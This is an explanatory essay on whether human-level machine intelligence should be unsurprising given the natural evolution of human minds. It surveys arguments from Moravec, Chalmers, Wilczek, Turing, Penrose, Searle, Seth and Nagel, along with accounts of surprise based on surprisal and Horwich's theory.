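# Is human-level machine intelligence unsurprising, given that nature produced humans?

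## What does it mean to call machine intelligence unsurprising?

Natural processes produced human minds without any understanding of thought, so thinking can arise without a maker who understands it. Engineers should therefore be able to build machines that think as well as people do, and such machines should be no more puzzling than people are. Critics reply that an engineered mind may be harder to understand or predict than an evolved one.

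In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) trace versions of the argument to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who was making it in 1976, and to the philosopher David Chalmers, who set it out as premises and a conclusion in 2010. Moravec compared the builders of thinking machines to the pioneers of flight. Birds, bats and insects flew long before people did, which showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible. Moravec saw animal and human brains as the same kind of evidence for intelligence, which philosophers call an existence proof: a single actual case that shows a thing is possible. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "evolutionary argument" for the stronger claim that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers probably can too.

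Shulman and Bostrom define human-level machine intelligence as a machine that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. They doubt that any machine will ever be exactly at the human level in every domain, except perhaps a close copy of a human brain, because software is already far ahead of people in many fields. A machine that has only just caught up with us in its weakest domain will probably be well past us in most others. The definition concerns what a machine can do, not whether it has experiences.

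Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits spread through a population because their bearers leave more surviving offspring. It has no foresight and did not aim at intelligence. The evolutionary argument relies on physicalism, the view that minds are wholly the product of physical processes. If human minds depended partly on something non-physical, evolution's success with brains would be a poor guide to what engineers can do with silicon.

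Large neural networks have made the question topical, and engineers do not write their abilities into them line by line. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights, often many billions of them. A language model converts text into numbers, uses the weights to multiply and combine those numbers over many layers, and outputs a probability for each word that might come next. Training starts with random weights, so the first guesses are worthless. A program compares each guess with the word that actually came next in some human text and computes an error, L, which is large when the network gave that word a low probability. The program then uses calculus to find how much L would change if each weight w changed slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces L (w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step).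 It repeats this over enormous quantities of text. Engineers usually add further rounds in which the error depends on people's ratings of the answers, or on whether the network solved a problem correctly. Nobody chooses the individual weights or needs to know what any one of them contributes.

### Four claims

Someone who calls machine intelligence unsurprising may mean any of four things. The weakest claim is that such machines are possible, meaning that no law of nature forbids them. A stronger claim is that they are feasible, meaning that engineers can build one with the materials, money and ingenuity they have. A third is that informed people should have expected such machines by a certain date. A fourth is that, once the machines exist, we understand them well enough to explain what they do and predict what they will do next.

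Each of these claims needs its own evidence. The Sun shows that fusion can produce energy, but not how to build a power station. The physicists of the 1950s who expected fusion electricity within a couple of decades were wrong about the date, though their physics was right. Brewers made drinkable beer for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive.

Shulman and Bostrom read Moravec and Chalmers as using human evolution to argue that human-level machine intelligence is feasible within this century. That claim combines possibility, feasibility and a rough date. Whether engineers would understand intelligence is a separate question. The evolutionary argument starts from a process that made minds without understanding anything. If that is a reason to think engineers can build intelligence without a theory of it, it is also a reason to expect that they might still lack a theory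 after they succeed.

### Surprise as low probability

"Unsurprising" needs as much care as "intelligence". Information theorists measure how unexpected an event is by its surprisal,

s = −log2 P,

where P is the probability that one gave the event beforehand and the unit is the bit. An event with P = 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprisal. An event with P = 1/1000 carries about 10 bits, since 2 multiplied by itself ten times is 1,024. A certainty carries none, and every halving of the probability adds one bit. (The error that a language model's training reduces is, up to a choice of units, the average surprisal of the true next word.)

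Statisticians often explain the surprisal scale with coins, where s bits is the surprisal of s heads in s tosses of a fair coin. *On the Ambiguities of Incompatibility in Frequentist Inference* (2025) puts the number of heads in a row it takes to suspect the coin at four or five for someone who is merely curious, and seven or eight if a false accusation would have serious consequences. With a fair coin, the probabilities of these runs range from 1 in 16 to 1 in 256. The formula measures how improbable an event is, but how improbable is too improbable depends on the person and the stakes.

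Surprisal also depends on what one assumed. *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability* (2026) treats it as a function of a hypothesis, with the data and the background assumptions held fixed, so the same data can be more or less surprising under different hypotheses. If one engineer in the year 2000 gave human-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2030, and another gave it one chance in a thousand, its arrival by then would have a surprisal of 1 bit for the first and about 10 bits for the second. The question of how surprising it is is therefore incomplete unless it specifies to whom and on what assumptions.

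A worse difficulty is that the formula gives the same value to outcomes that nobody considers equally surprising. If you toss a fair coin twenty times, the probability of getting heads every time is 1 in 1,048,576, or 20 bits. The exact sequence HTTHTHHHTTHTTHHTHTHT has the same probability, so it also gets 20 bits.

One solution is to group outcomes by kind. Of the possible sequences, 184,756 contain ten heads, so "ten heads in some order" has a probability of about 0.18 and a surprisal of only 2.5 bits. The personal blog post *Probability and Surprising Events* (2014) takes roughly this approach. But a sequence that strictly alternates between heads and tails also contains ten heads, and it would make most people suspect the coin. Grouping outcomes by their number of heads gives the right answer only if we already know which features of a sequence matter.

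Nick Bostrom collects similar cases in *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, a chapter on whether the physical constants that permit life need explaining. If somebody wins a lottery with a billion tickets, we are not surprised, because someone had to win. If one person wins three lotteries with a thousand tickets each, we suspect fraud. For that person, either result has a probability of one in a billion, or a surprisal of about 30 bits, so we can't use surprisal to tell the two cases apart.

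### Surprise as trouble for an assumption

In *Probability and Evidence* (2016; first published in 1982), the philosopher Paul Horwich offers an account of the difference between surprising events and merely improbable ones. He begins with the natural idea that an event surprises us when we firmly believed it would not happen. He thinks such a belief is sufficient for surprise but not necessary, because the explosion of the moon would surprise us even if we had never thought about it. On his account, an improbable event is surprising only if it also casts doubt on the assumptions that made it seem improbable.

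Baras (2019), in *Why Do Certain States of Affairs Call Out for Explanation?*, puts the account in symbols. Let E be the event and C our beliefs about the circumstances. E is surprising when P(E) is close to zero and P(C|E), the probability of C after we learn E, is far below P(C).

Suppose that before the twenty tosses you gave one chance in ten thousand to the coin's having two heads, and otherwise took it to be fair. A two-headed coin always gives twenty heads, while a fair coin does so about once in a million trials. After twenty heads, Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence) cuts your confidence that the coin is fair from 99.99 per cent to just under 1 per cent. The mixed sequence raises it to 100 per cent, because a two-headed coin cannot land tails. Twenty heads is therefore strong evidence against fairness and the mixed sequence supports it, even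 though the two were equally improbable for a fair coin. Similarly, three lottery wins favour the hypothesis of a rigged draw, while a single win in a huge lottery hardly does.

Baras points out that Horwich's text contains two ideas, and readers have often confused them. One is that the event undermines what we assumed. The other is that some rival hypothesis, not too implausible at the start, would have made the event likely. Horwich told Baras that the first is his official account and the second is only one way of satisfying it. The coin example fits both ideas. But an event can fit the first without the second, because a person may have good reason to give up an assumption before anybody has thought of a replacement. This could easily happen to someone whose theory of the mind had ruled out thinking machines.

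Harker, in *A Surprise for Horwich* (2012), argues that the definition misses important features of surprise. In Baras's retelling, his objection, which George Schlesinger had made earlier, is that we can be surprised even when no assumption is in danger. If an oracle guarantees that a die is fair and it then lands on five ten times in a row, we are more astonished than ever, though we have no reason to doubt that the die is fair. Baras answers by separating the feeling of surprise from a reason to look for an explanation. The winner of a million-dollar lottery is amazed but has no reason to suspect anything. After a thousand heads in a row, another head amazes nobody, but the run needs an explanation as much as before. *Why Throwing 92 Heads in a Row Is Not Surprising* goes further and defends the character in Tom Stoppard's play who decides that a run of 92 heads should cause no surprise,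 because each coin taken singly was as likely to land heads as tails.

Baras objects that rival hypotheses are easy to invent. For any sequence of coin tosses, one can imagine a magician who likes exactly that sequence and controls the coin. Horwich excludes such magicians by requiring the rival hypothesis to have had some real probability beforehand. But then, Baras argues, Bayes' theorem alone determines how our beliefs should change, and the event's surprisingness gives us no extra reason to believe anything. This counts against the account for Baras's purposes, because he is looking for a mark of events that call for explanation in their own right. It does little harm for the question of thinking machines, where we need only know what people assumed, how improbable those assumptions made the machine, and how much its arrival should change those assumptions.

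His distinction between the feeling and the reason also applies to machine intelligence. People who have used a capable machine every day for a year stop marvelling at it, just as nobody marvels at the thousand-and-first head. Their lack of surprise doesn't show that anyone has explained the machine.

### Which assumption would a thinking machine upset?

How surprising human-level machine intelligence is depends on what the observer already believes. A woman in 1990 who is 99 per cent sure that thought requires something non-physical might give such a machine a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing by 2030 if she is right, and a 50 per cent chance if she is wrong. Her overall probability is then 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.006, so the machine's appearance by 2030 would have a surprisal of about 7.4 bits. If it did appear by then, her confidence that thought requires something non-physical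 should fall from 99 per cent to about 17 per cent.

Suppose a physicalist of the same year is 99 per cent sure that intelligence is so intricate that engineers will need centuries to build it, and otherwise uses the same numbers. His surprisal is also 7.4 bits, and his confidence falls just as far. Both would say that the machine surprised them, but they would mean different things by it, because she has to revise her view of what minds are and he has to revise only his view of how hard they are to make.

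Each of the four claims has an opposing assumption of this sort. The claim about possibility conflicts with the belief that minds need more than physics, and the claim about feasibility with the belief that only someone who understands intelligence could build it. The claim about timing conflicts with estimates that knowledge and computing power would grow slowly. The claim about understanding conflicts with the belief that a method that works by adjusting billions of numbers might not give anyone an explanation.

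The evolutionary argument is best seen as an attempt to rule out in advance the assumption that a mind needs a maker with understanding. If human beings already show that a mind can come from a process with no understanding, we should have dropped that assumption long before any machine arrived. The machine would then be no more surprising than heads from a coin we know has two heads. The argument is less help in predicting when such a machine will arrive, and it does not show that the builders will understand what they have built.

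The woman in the example can still keep her belief by saying that the machine performs as well as a person but does not think.

### Have machines reached human level?

Much of the present dispute is about that reply, and some of it is about what standard a machine must meet. The usual term is artificial general intelligence (AGI). Writers define it differently, and only some of them equate it with human-level machine intelligence.

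In a comment for the journal *Nature* in early 2026, four scholars at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued that language models already have general intelligence by any reasonable standard. According to Erika Johnson, who described the comment for their university, they required breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth in each. They did not require perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike design or a body, because we credit people with general intelligence even when they lack one or more of these. They sorted the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation, for which they could cite a March 2025 test in which judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the real humans. The middle tier includes gold-medal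 performance at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. They held that the best models had passed the lower two.

This is a lower bar than human-level machine intelligence as Shulman and Bostrom define it. A brilliant person who cannot read a map is still generally intelligent, but a machine that fell short of people in several domains of interest would not meet Shulman and Bostrom's definition, even if it excelled in others. One can accept everything Chen and his colleagues say about individual humans and still hold that the models of early 2026 did not meet that definition. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the comment, objects that Chen and his colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as though the terms meant the same thing, and it criticizes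 their question more than their answer.

A deeper objection is that performance is the wrong evidence. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* traces the claim to functionalism, the theory that a mind is defined by what it does, not what it is made of. Under this theory, a machine that consistently behaves intelligently is intelligent. The article argues that a language model is a mass of numerical rules for finding plausible next words, and that the industry has designed it to produce the signs we would otherwise take as evidence of thought. Better scores cannot answer this objection, because it concerns what scores are evidence of. But it does less damage than it seems to the definition used here, which concerns only performance. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, also rejects the claim.

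The lack of an agreed test has had commercial consequences. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in October 2025 that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. The article asks how such a panel would decide.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues conclude that differing definitions explain some, but not all, of the disagreement among forecasters. Wording can matter a great deal. In one survey of researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Yet people with similar training, in the same organisations and with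 the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

Even the scholars who say that machines have reached general intelligence don't claim to understand them. Bergen, who wrote the *Nature* comment with three others, told Johnson that researchers had built highly capable systems, "but we do not understand why we were successful".

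## Does the natural origin of human minds show that a machine could have one?

The claim that a machine could have a mind is the weakest of the four, and people were arguing for it long before computers existed. In 1872 the English writer Samuel Butler published *Erewhon*, a satirical novel about a hidden country whose people had destroyed their more advanced machines, fearing that the machines would one day overtake them. Three chapters are presented as a translation of the treatise that persuaded them. *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'* (Atmore, 2014) traces these chapters to newspaper articles Butler wrote in New Zealand in the early 1860s, soon after he read Darwin's *Origin of Species*. It is unclear how seriously Butler meant any of it.

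Butler's *The Book of the Machines* opens with the earth as a hot ball whose crust is slowly cooling. It argues that a human watching from outside, knowing no physical science, would have thought it impossible for anything conscious to develop there. Yet consciousness did develop, so there may be "new channels dug out for consciousness" that we cannot yet detect. Butler's fictional author adds that machines may not always have as little consciousness as they do now, since a mollusc doesn't have much either.

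He then argues from plants that close their petals on a fly but ignore a drop of rain. If this apparently mechanical behaviour contains a little consciousness, the higher machines may contain the beginnings of it too. If it contains none, then human beings descended from things that had no consciousness, and we have no prior reason to think it improbable that conscious machines could descend from unconscious ones. The only difficulty he sees is that machines do not seem to reproduce. He answers that they do, but with an extreme division of labour, in which one set of workers "breeds" each part of a steam engine and another set puts the parts together.

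Atmore finds two conclusions in the opening passage. One is that there is no reason in nature why machines should not develop consciousness. The other is that it would not matter if machines could never have our kind of consciousness, because they might have another kind. He objects that the reasoning denies the uniformity of nature, the assumption that the processes we observe now have always worked the same way. He compares Butler's author with the theologian William Paley, who supposed there was a time before creation when the present laws of nature did not apply.

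The objection would be stronger if Butler's observer had known physics and still been wrong. He doesn't know physics, so his mistake doesn't require the laws to have changed. New things can arise under constant laws. A cooling planet has a first rainfall and a first frost, and the same laws allowed for both while its surface was molten. Uniformity also supports Butler's argument, because if today's laws once let consciousness arise from rock and water, they don't rule out in general that it can arise from unconscious matter.

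The story proves little. The observer would also have denied that the cinder could produce a stone that falls upwards, and he would have been right. His error about consciousness shows that we shouldn't call something impossible merely because we cannot imagine how it would happen, but it gives us no positive reason to think that a machine can become conscious.

### From matter to machines

The physicist Frank Wilczek, a winner of the Nobel Prize in 2004, offers a positive reason in "The Unity of Intelligence", his chapter in John Brockman's collection *Possible Minds* (2019). The blog post *Frank Wilczek's simple answer to three contentious questions about AI*, on bobmorris.biz, condenses the argument to four steps:

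1. Human minds arise from matter.
2. Matter behaves as physicists describe it.
3. So human minds arise from physical processes, which people understand and can copy artificially.
4. So natural intelligence is one case of artificial intelligence.

The questions in the post's title are whether an artificial intelligence could be conscious, creative or evil. Wilczek thinks it would be very surprising if the answer to any of them were no.

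Wilczek (2014), in *Mind Versus Matter*, starts from the idea that mind emerges from matter, which Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, called the "astonishing hypothesis". Wilczek supports it with three developments. Physicists have learned what matter is, and it can do far more than earlier thinkers imagined. Computers play chess and plan journeys by pure computation, although people once thought these tasks required a mind. And biologists have traced many aspects of perception to events in particular molecules. Wilczek admits that memory, emotion and creative thought remain to be explained, but he knows of nothing that would prevent an explanation.

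Wilczek also draws evidence from precision experiments in an interview with Plasencia, *Physicists Have Always Been Philosophers*. Physicists who make delicate measurements must correct for passing trucks, stray electric and magnetic fields and small temperature changes, but they have never had to correct for what anybody in the room was thinking. He calls this circumstantial evidence that no separate mental world acts on the physical one. "Circumstantial" seems right, because a believer in a non-physical mind would expect it to act inside its owner's brain, where few precision experiments take place.

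Most of the difficulty lies in the third step, because "understand" can mean two things. Physicists understand the laws that govern the atoms in a brain, but nobody yet understands how those atoms, arranged as they are, produce a thought. Similarly, someone who knows every rule of chess may still not know why a grandmaster moved her bishop. Wilczek told Plasencia that physicists have no model of consciousness based on quantum mechanics, though he thinks the obstacles are technical. In *An E-Mail "Interview"* with the journalist Daniel Arjona, he named the emergence of mind from matter as the biggest challenge for physics.

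The phrase "can copy" is also too strong, because a galaxy is physical and nobody can make one. But Wilczek needs only a much weaker claim to show that artificial minds are possible. If physicalism is true, an atom-for-atom duplicate of a living person would think, because it would lack nothing physical. No known law forbids assembling such a duplicate, although nobody has any idea how to do it. Physicalism therefore implies that an artificial mind is possible, but it leaves open whether such a mind could be anything we would ordinarily call a machine, such as a computer made of silicon and metal.

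The last step sounds odd, since nobody made the first human beings. Wilczek (2015) puts the point better in *Three Observations on Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that if mind emerges from matter, then all intelligence is machine intelligence, and natural and artificial intelligence differ only in how they came about. He warns that the word "only" hides a lot. Brains use huge numbers of noisy, analogue units that all work at once, while most computers use much faster digital units that work one after another.

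In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, John Tooby (2015), a founder of evolutionary psychology, says that he is himself a machine that thinks. He argues that we know machines can think like humans because such machines have been all over the landscape for millennia. This is true if a machine is any physical system whose parts obey laws. But if a machine is something that people build, Tooby's existence shows only that matter can think, and leaves open how to build a machine that does. Tooby doubted that merely adding more transistors would produce general intelligence, because he held that any program that makes a system clever about one thing makes it stupid about others.

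Neither man took the possibility of such machines to mean they would come soon. Wilczek (2019), in *Ecology of Intelligence*, expected artificial intelligence to take decades, if not centuries, to surpass human intelligence.

### If minds need souls

Tooby dismisses people who reject physicalism as holding "vestigial metaphysical objections". Alan Turing, the mathematician whose work underlies the theory of computation, discussed their view in a little more detail in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The first objection he lists is the theological one, which holds that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, and that God gave souls to men and women but not to animals or machines, so no animal or machine can think.

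Turing was not much impressed by theological arguments, and recalled that people had once quoted scripture against Copernicus. But he answered this one on its own terms, arguing that it limits God's power. An almighty God could surely give a soul to an elephant if he saw fit, presumably along with a brain good enough to use it, and the same goes for a machine. People who build such machines would no more usurp God's power to create souls than parents do when they have children. In both cases, people provide a dwelling for a soul that God creates.

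If Turing is right, someone can reject physicalism and still have no reason to call thinking machines impossible. To rule them out, a religious believer must also assume that God would refuse to give a machine a soul, and the idea of a soul doesn't imply this. But Turing's reply makes thinking machines depend on God's willingness to give them souls. Human beings would then show that God gives souls to human bodies, which is little evidence about what he would do for a computer.

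### The emulation argument

David Chalmers gives a more direct argument from the brain to the machine in *The Singularity* (2010), which he calls the emulation argument. To emulate a brain is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce roughly how its owner behaves. His premises are that the human brain is a machine, that we will be able to emulate it before long (within centuries), and that if we emulate it, there will be artificial intelligence (AI) of at least average human level. He concludes that such AI will exist before long unless a disaster, a loss of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way. The date does not affect whether such AI is possible in principle.

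Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose law-governed parts interact in law-governed ways. Every other organ seems to be a machine in this sense, and he sees no reason to think the brain is an exception. He supports the second premise by claiming that a computer can simulate the smallest physical processes as closely as we like, and that we can emulate any machine by simulating those processes.

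Simulating a physical system "as closely as one likes" can take enormous computing resources. A full quantum description of n particles that each have two possible states takes up to 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. No ordinary computer could simulate a brain this way, so a practical emulation would have to work at a coarser level, such as neurons and their connections. That would work only if the finer detail makes little difference to behaviour. This may well be true, because the emulation needs to match only approximate patterns of behaviour, and the brain itself keeps working through constant random disturbances from heat.

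The third premise is nearly true by definition. If we measure intelligence by behaviour, then a machine that reproduces the behaviour of an ordinary intelligent person is intelligent. It would have that person's weaknesses as well as strengths, and would be the one case Shulman and Bostrom allowed of a machine almost exactly at the human level.

The emulation argument doesn't depend on how the brain originated. It would be just as good if a god had designed the brain, provided that the brain worked mechanically. Chalmers gives an evolutionary argument too, but in his reply to 26 commentaries, also called *The Singularity*, he gives it a secondary role because of doubts about the complexity of evolution and about how lucky we may have been. The natural origin of minds still indirectly supports the first premise of his emulation argument. If only physical ingredients went into making the brain,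 it is reasonable to expect that only physical processes keep it going.

Some commentators thought an emulated brain would lack something essential to human intelligence, such as a body or a culture. Chalmers answers that engineers could supply both, by giving the system a robot body and other intelligent systems to interact with, or by simulating the surroundings along with the brain. That would require more computing power but no new principle.

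Chalmers takes more seriously the view that a non-physical mind intervenes in the brain, a form of dualism that goes back to Descartes. He is sympathetic to some kinds of dualism about consciousness, but he finds little evidence for this one, and he notes that engineers might be able to emulate even a non-physical influence. He does not consider the matter entirely settled.

### Could the brain do something no computer can?

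A brain might be wholly physical and still do things that no computer can do. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that human mathematicians do such things, using a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed that for any set F of axioms and mechanical rules of proof strong enough for basic arithmetic, one can construct a sentence of arithmetic, G, that in effect says F cannot prove G. If F could prove G, F would prove something false. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G, and G is true.

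Lucas reasoned that any computer that produces theorems works like some such F. A human who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true, even though the computer cannot prove it. Since this applies to every computer, Lucas concluded that no computer is the equal of a human mind.

Hilary Putnam had already answered an argument of this kind in 1960. A person can see that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, but F can prove that too. To assert G itself, she has to know that F is consistent, and nobody could be expected to know that about a system complicated enough to match a human brain. People also contradict themselves fairly often, so it isn't obvious that the system that describes them is consistent.

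The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose built a more elaborate version in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He assumed that human mathematical insight follows a procedure a computer could run, and that mathematicians could know this procedure is sound, meaning that it never leads to a false result. He derived a contradiction from these assumptions and concluded that insight follows no such procedure. Chalmers argued in a 1995 commentary that Penrose had rejected the wrong assumption. He said the belief that we can know our own reasoning is sound leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not our brains work like computers. If he is right, the contradiction shows a limit on self-knowledge and does not distinguish people from machines.

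Penrose also proposed that the physical process responsible lies in quantum events in the brain whose outcome no computer could calculate. Atmore describes this as the view that the processes behind consciousness are non-deterministic. But Penrose needs more than chance, because a computer with a source of random numbers can imitate chance.

Even if Penrose were right about the brain, he would not have shown that thinking machines are impossible. Chalmers points out that an artificial mind need not be a computer in the usual sense. Penrose accepts that the brain is a mechanical system, so engineers might build other systems that use the same quantum processes. However remarkable the brain's abilities are, its existence shows that matter can produce them.

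Chalmers makes a similar reply to the logician Selmer Bringsjord, who argues that people belong to a higher class of information processor than any computer. Chalmers adds that such classes are a poor measure of intelligence. If human brains are computable, then mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein all belong to the same class, despite enormous differences in intelligence. But if Penrose is right, an emulation on ordinary hardware would fail no matter how large the computer, and today's digital machines could not reach the whole range of human thought.

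Hubert Dreyfus (1972) made a narrower objection. Chalmers summarises him as denying that the brain follows rules for manipulating symbols, while allowing that it might be a mechanical system of another sort, such as a network of simple connected units. Neural networks, the most successful present method, are systems of that sort, so the objection counts against programming a computer with such rules but not against neural networks.

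### Could the living material matter?

Perhaps a computer could match everything the brain does and still lack a mind because it is made of the wrong stuff. The best-known argument on this subject is in John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle, a philosopher, imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a book of rules. People pass in questions in Chinese. The rules tell him which shapes to write in response to which other shapes, and by following them he produces answers that a native speaker would accept. He has done everything that a computer running the same program does, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

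A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rules, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that the man's head would then contain a second system that understands Chinese, even though the man does not.

Searle accepted that machines can think, because he held that brains are machines and that anything with the same causal powers as a brain would also have a mind. But he argued that a simulation does not automatically have the powers of what it simulates. A simulated rainstorm, for example, leaves nobody wet. A simulated pocket calculator, however, does add, so whether a simulated brain thinks depends on whether thinking is more like raining or adding. Much of what people mean by intelligence looks more like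 adding. If a simulated mathematician produces a valid proof, the theorem has been proved, and a correct translation from a simulated translator is still a correct translation. Consciousness may be more like rain, in which case a simulated brain might not be conscious.

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers argues that a system that duplicated a brain's internal computational structure, as well as its outputs, would also duplicate the important inner aspects of the mind, including consciousness. In his best-known argument for this, he imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the old cells did. Her behaviour never changes, and she still says that she sees red as vividly as before. If the chips could not support consciousness, hers would either fade while she sincerely reported that nothing had happened, or disappear all at once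 when the surgeons replaced a single neuron. Chalmers finds both outcomes very implausible and concludes that her consciousness would survive.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, doubts that such chips could exist. In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), he defends a view close to Searle's, that consciousness may depend on properties of living things. One can separate a computer's program from its hardware and run it on another machine. Seth argues that a brain has no such clean division, because what a neuron does is inseparable from its chemistry and from the constant work of keeping itself alive. A chip that did everything a neuron does might therefore have to be another living cell. He also thinks that much of experience arises from how the brain predicts and regulates the state of the body. Seth presents his view as a serious possibility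 and does not claim to have proved it.

Noema's *Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI* takes the opposite view. It points out that living and synthetic beings obey the same physical laws, and argues that progress in bioengineering and related fields makes it hard to maintain a sharp division between them. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks living matter contains a special ingredient. It is a weaker answer to Seth, because things that obey the same laws can still have very different properties. Copper, for example, conducts electricity far better than glass. Whether consciousness needs metabolism is a question for experiment and theory, but nobody has yet found a test that both sides accept.

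If Seth is right, conscious machines would have to be alive in some sense, and engineers might have to grow them. That would rule out conscious laptops, but not all conscious artefacts.

### Intelligence without consciousness

Seth also argues that people too readily assume that intelligence and consciousness go together because they do in us. A machine might do all the intellectual work of a human being and experience nothing. The most extreme critics described in Long Now's *life intelligence consciousness* go further and hold that a model cannot be an intelligent entity, no matter what it does.

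Chalmers avoids this dispute by measuring intelligence, for the purposes of his argument, wholly by behaviour, meaning the physical outputs that a system produces or is disposed to produce. He does this because systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious, or even truly intelligent.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that would satisfy such a stipulation. It stores a sensible response for every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up the next one. It would talk like an intelligent person, although all the intelligence would be that of the people who wrote the entries. The machine is logically possible, but nobody could build it. With an alphabet of 30 characters there are 30¹⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 characters, or about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷. Even if only a minute fraction of them made sense, the table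 would not fit into the universe. A real machine that copes well with open conversation must therefore use a more compact method than looking up whole conversations. That doesn't make it conscious, but it is hard to dismiss such a machine as a list of other people's answers.

A machine without conscious experience could still count as human-level machine intelligence, but this possibility raises a difficulty for Butler and Wilczek, because Butler wrote about consciousness throughout and Wilczek expects artificial intelligence to be capable of it. Human beings prove that matter can be both intelligent and conscious, but not that anything with human-level intelligence will also be conscious.

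### Is the origin of the mind itself explained?

All these writers treat the natural origin of the human mind as settled and argue from it. Thomas Nagel questions that starting point in *Mind and Cosmos* (2012). Nagel, an atheist, accepts that minds arose within nature, but denies that physics, chemistry and natural selection, as we now conceive them, can explain how.

Nagel's argument begins with what it is like to have an experience. He says a complete physical description of a brain would leave out how things seem to the creature whose brain it is. We then need to explain why certain physical organisms are conscious at all, and how the history of the universe came to produce them. Natural selection can explain why animals with certain behaviour survived, but if physics does not explain why that behaviour comes with experience, selection cannot explain it either. Nagel makes similar arguments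 about our ability to reason and about moral value. He thinks a satisfying account would show that the appearance of minds was to be expected and not a fluke. He suggests that the basic constituents of the world may already have some mental aspect, or that nature may contain laws that favour the development of life and mind.

Nagel treats the existence of minds as surprising in Horwich's sense, meaning that it casts doubt on the assumptions that made it improbable. The philosopher Elliott Sober, who reviewed the book in *Boston Review*, questioned whether remarkable things must have been likely to happen. Evolution may produce an improbable result, and a theory is not flawed for implying that the result was improbable. This reply answers Nagel's second question better than his first, because if a physical description of the brain leaves out experience, it does so no matter how probable brains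 were.

Brian Leiter and Michael Weisberg criticized Nagel's book in *The Nation*, arguing that hardly any scientist or philosopher believes everything must be reducible to physics in the strong sense that Nagel rejects. Biologists explain a great deal without deriving it from the laws of particles. They also objected to the weight he gives to common sense, which science has overturned many times. In the *New York Review of Books*, the biologist H. Allen Orr was more sympathetic to Nagel about consciousness, but he saw no evidence for laws that steer nature towards minds and noted that many evolutionary lineages show no tendency in that direction.

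Nagel's argument weakens Wilczek's case more than it weakens the bare claim that thinking machines are possible. If Nagel is right, physicists have not yet described everything about matter that is relevant to minds, and Wilczek's second and third steps both fail. But minds did arise in nature, as Nagel agrees, which shows that they are possible even if nobody can explain how. Whatever made them possible is presumably still at work. Nagel's own suggestions do not obviously favour living tissue over silicon. If the ultimate constituents of the world have a mental aspect, the atoms in a computer have it too, which fits Butler's suspicion that the germs of consciousness may already be in the machines.

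## If evolution produced human intelligence, can engineers?

An artificial mind could be possible but far beyond anyone's ability to build. The evolutionary argument is that engineers should be able to build one, because blind natural selection produced human minds.

In a 1976 passage that Shulman and Bostrom quote, Moravec wrote that the examples of intelligence in nature should give us "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". He drew an analogy with flying animals. These were good evidence that people could fly, but poor evidence that they would do so soon, since humans had always watched birds.

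Chalmers gives the argument in three lines:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

As in his emulation argument, "before long" means within centuries, and a defeater is something like a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research. He defends the second line by arguing that human-level intelligence is attainable because evolution produced it, and did so without intelligence or forethought. People who use their intelligence should in principle be able to produce it much faster.

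Chalmers lists several ways to resist the argument. Evolution may have had help from a superintelligent being or a non-mechanical process, or it may have depended on an enormous amount of luck or on a history too complex for anyone to duplicate. To clarify the dispute, he suggests adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" after "intelligence" in both premises. Anyone who believes in divine help or extraordinary luck must then reject the first premise, and the second becomes easier to accept.

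The added words don't settle the disagreement, but shift it to whether evolution produced human intelligence without extraordinary luck, which is a much stronger claim than the well-established fact that evolution produced it. They also don't answer one of his four objections, that a history can be mechanical and free of miracles but still too complicated to repeat. Chalmers claims only that the argument makes a case at first sight. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. He thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, and that nobody had come close to finding them.

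Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher and evolutionary biologist, heard Chalmers lecture on the subject in New York in 2009 and was scathing. He complained that Chalmers gave no positive reasons for his premises and left critics to disprove them. He thought the phrase "absent defeaters" reduced the argument to the claim that something will happen unless something stops it. He also objected to predicting growth in intelligence from growth in computing power, because nobody understood what causes intelligence and very fast machines had so far shown little of it.

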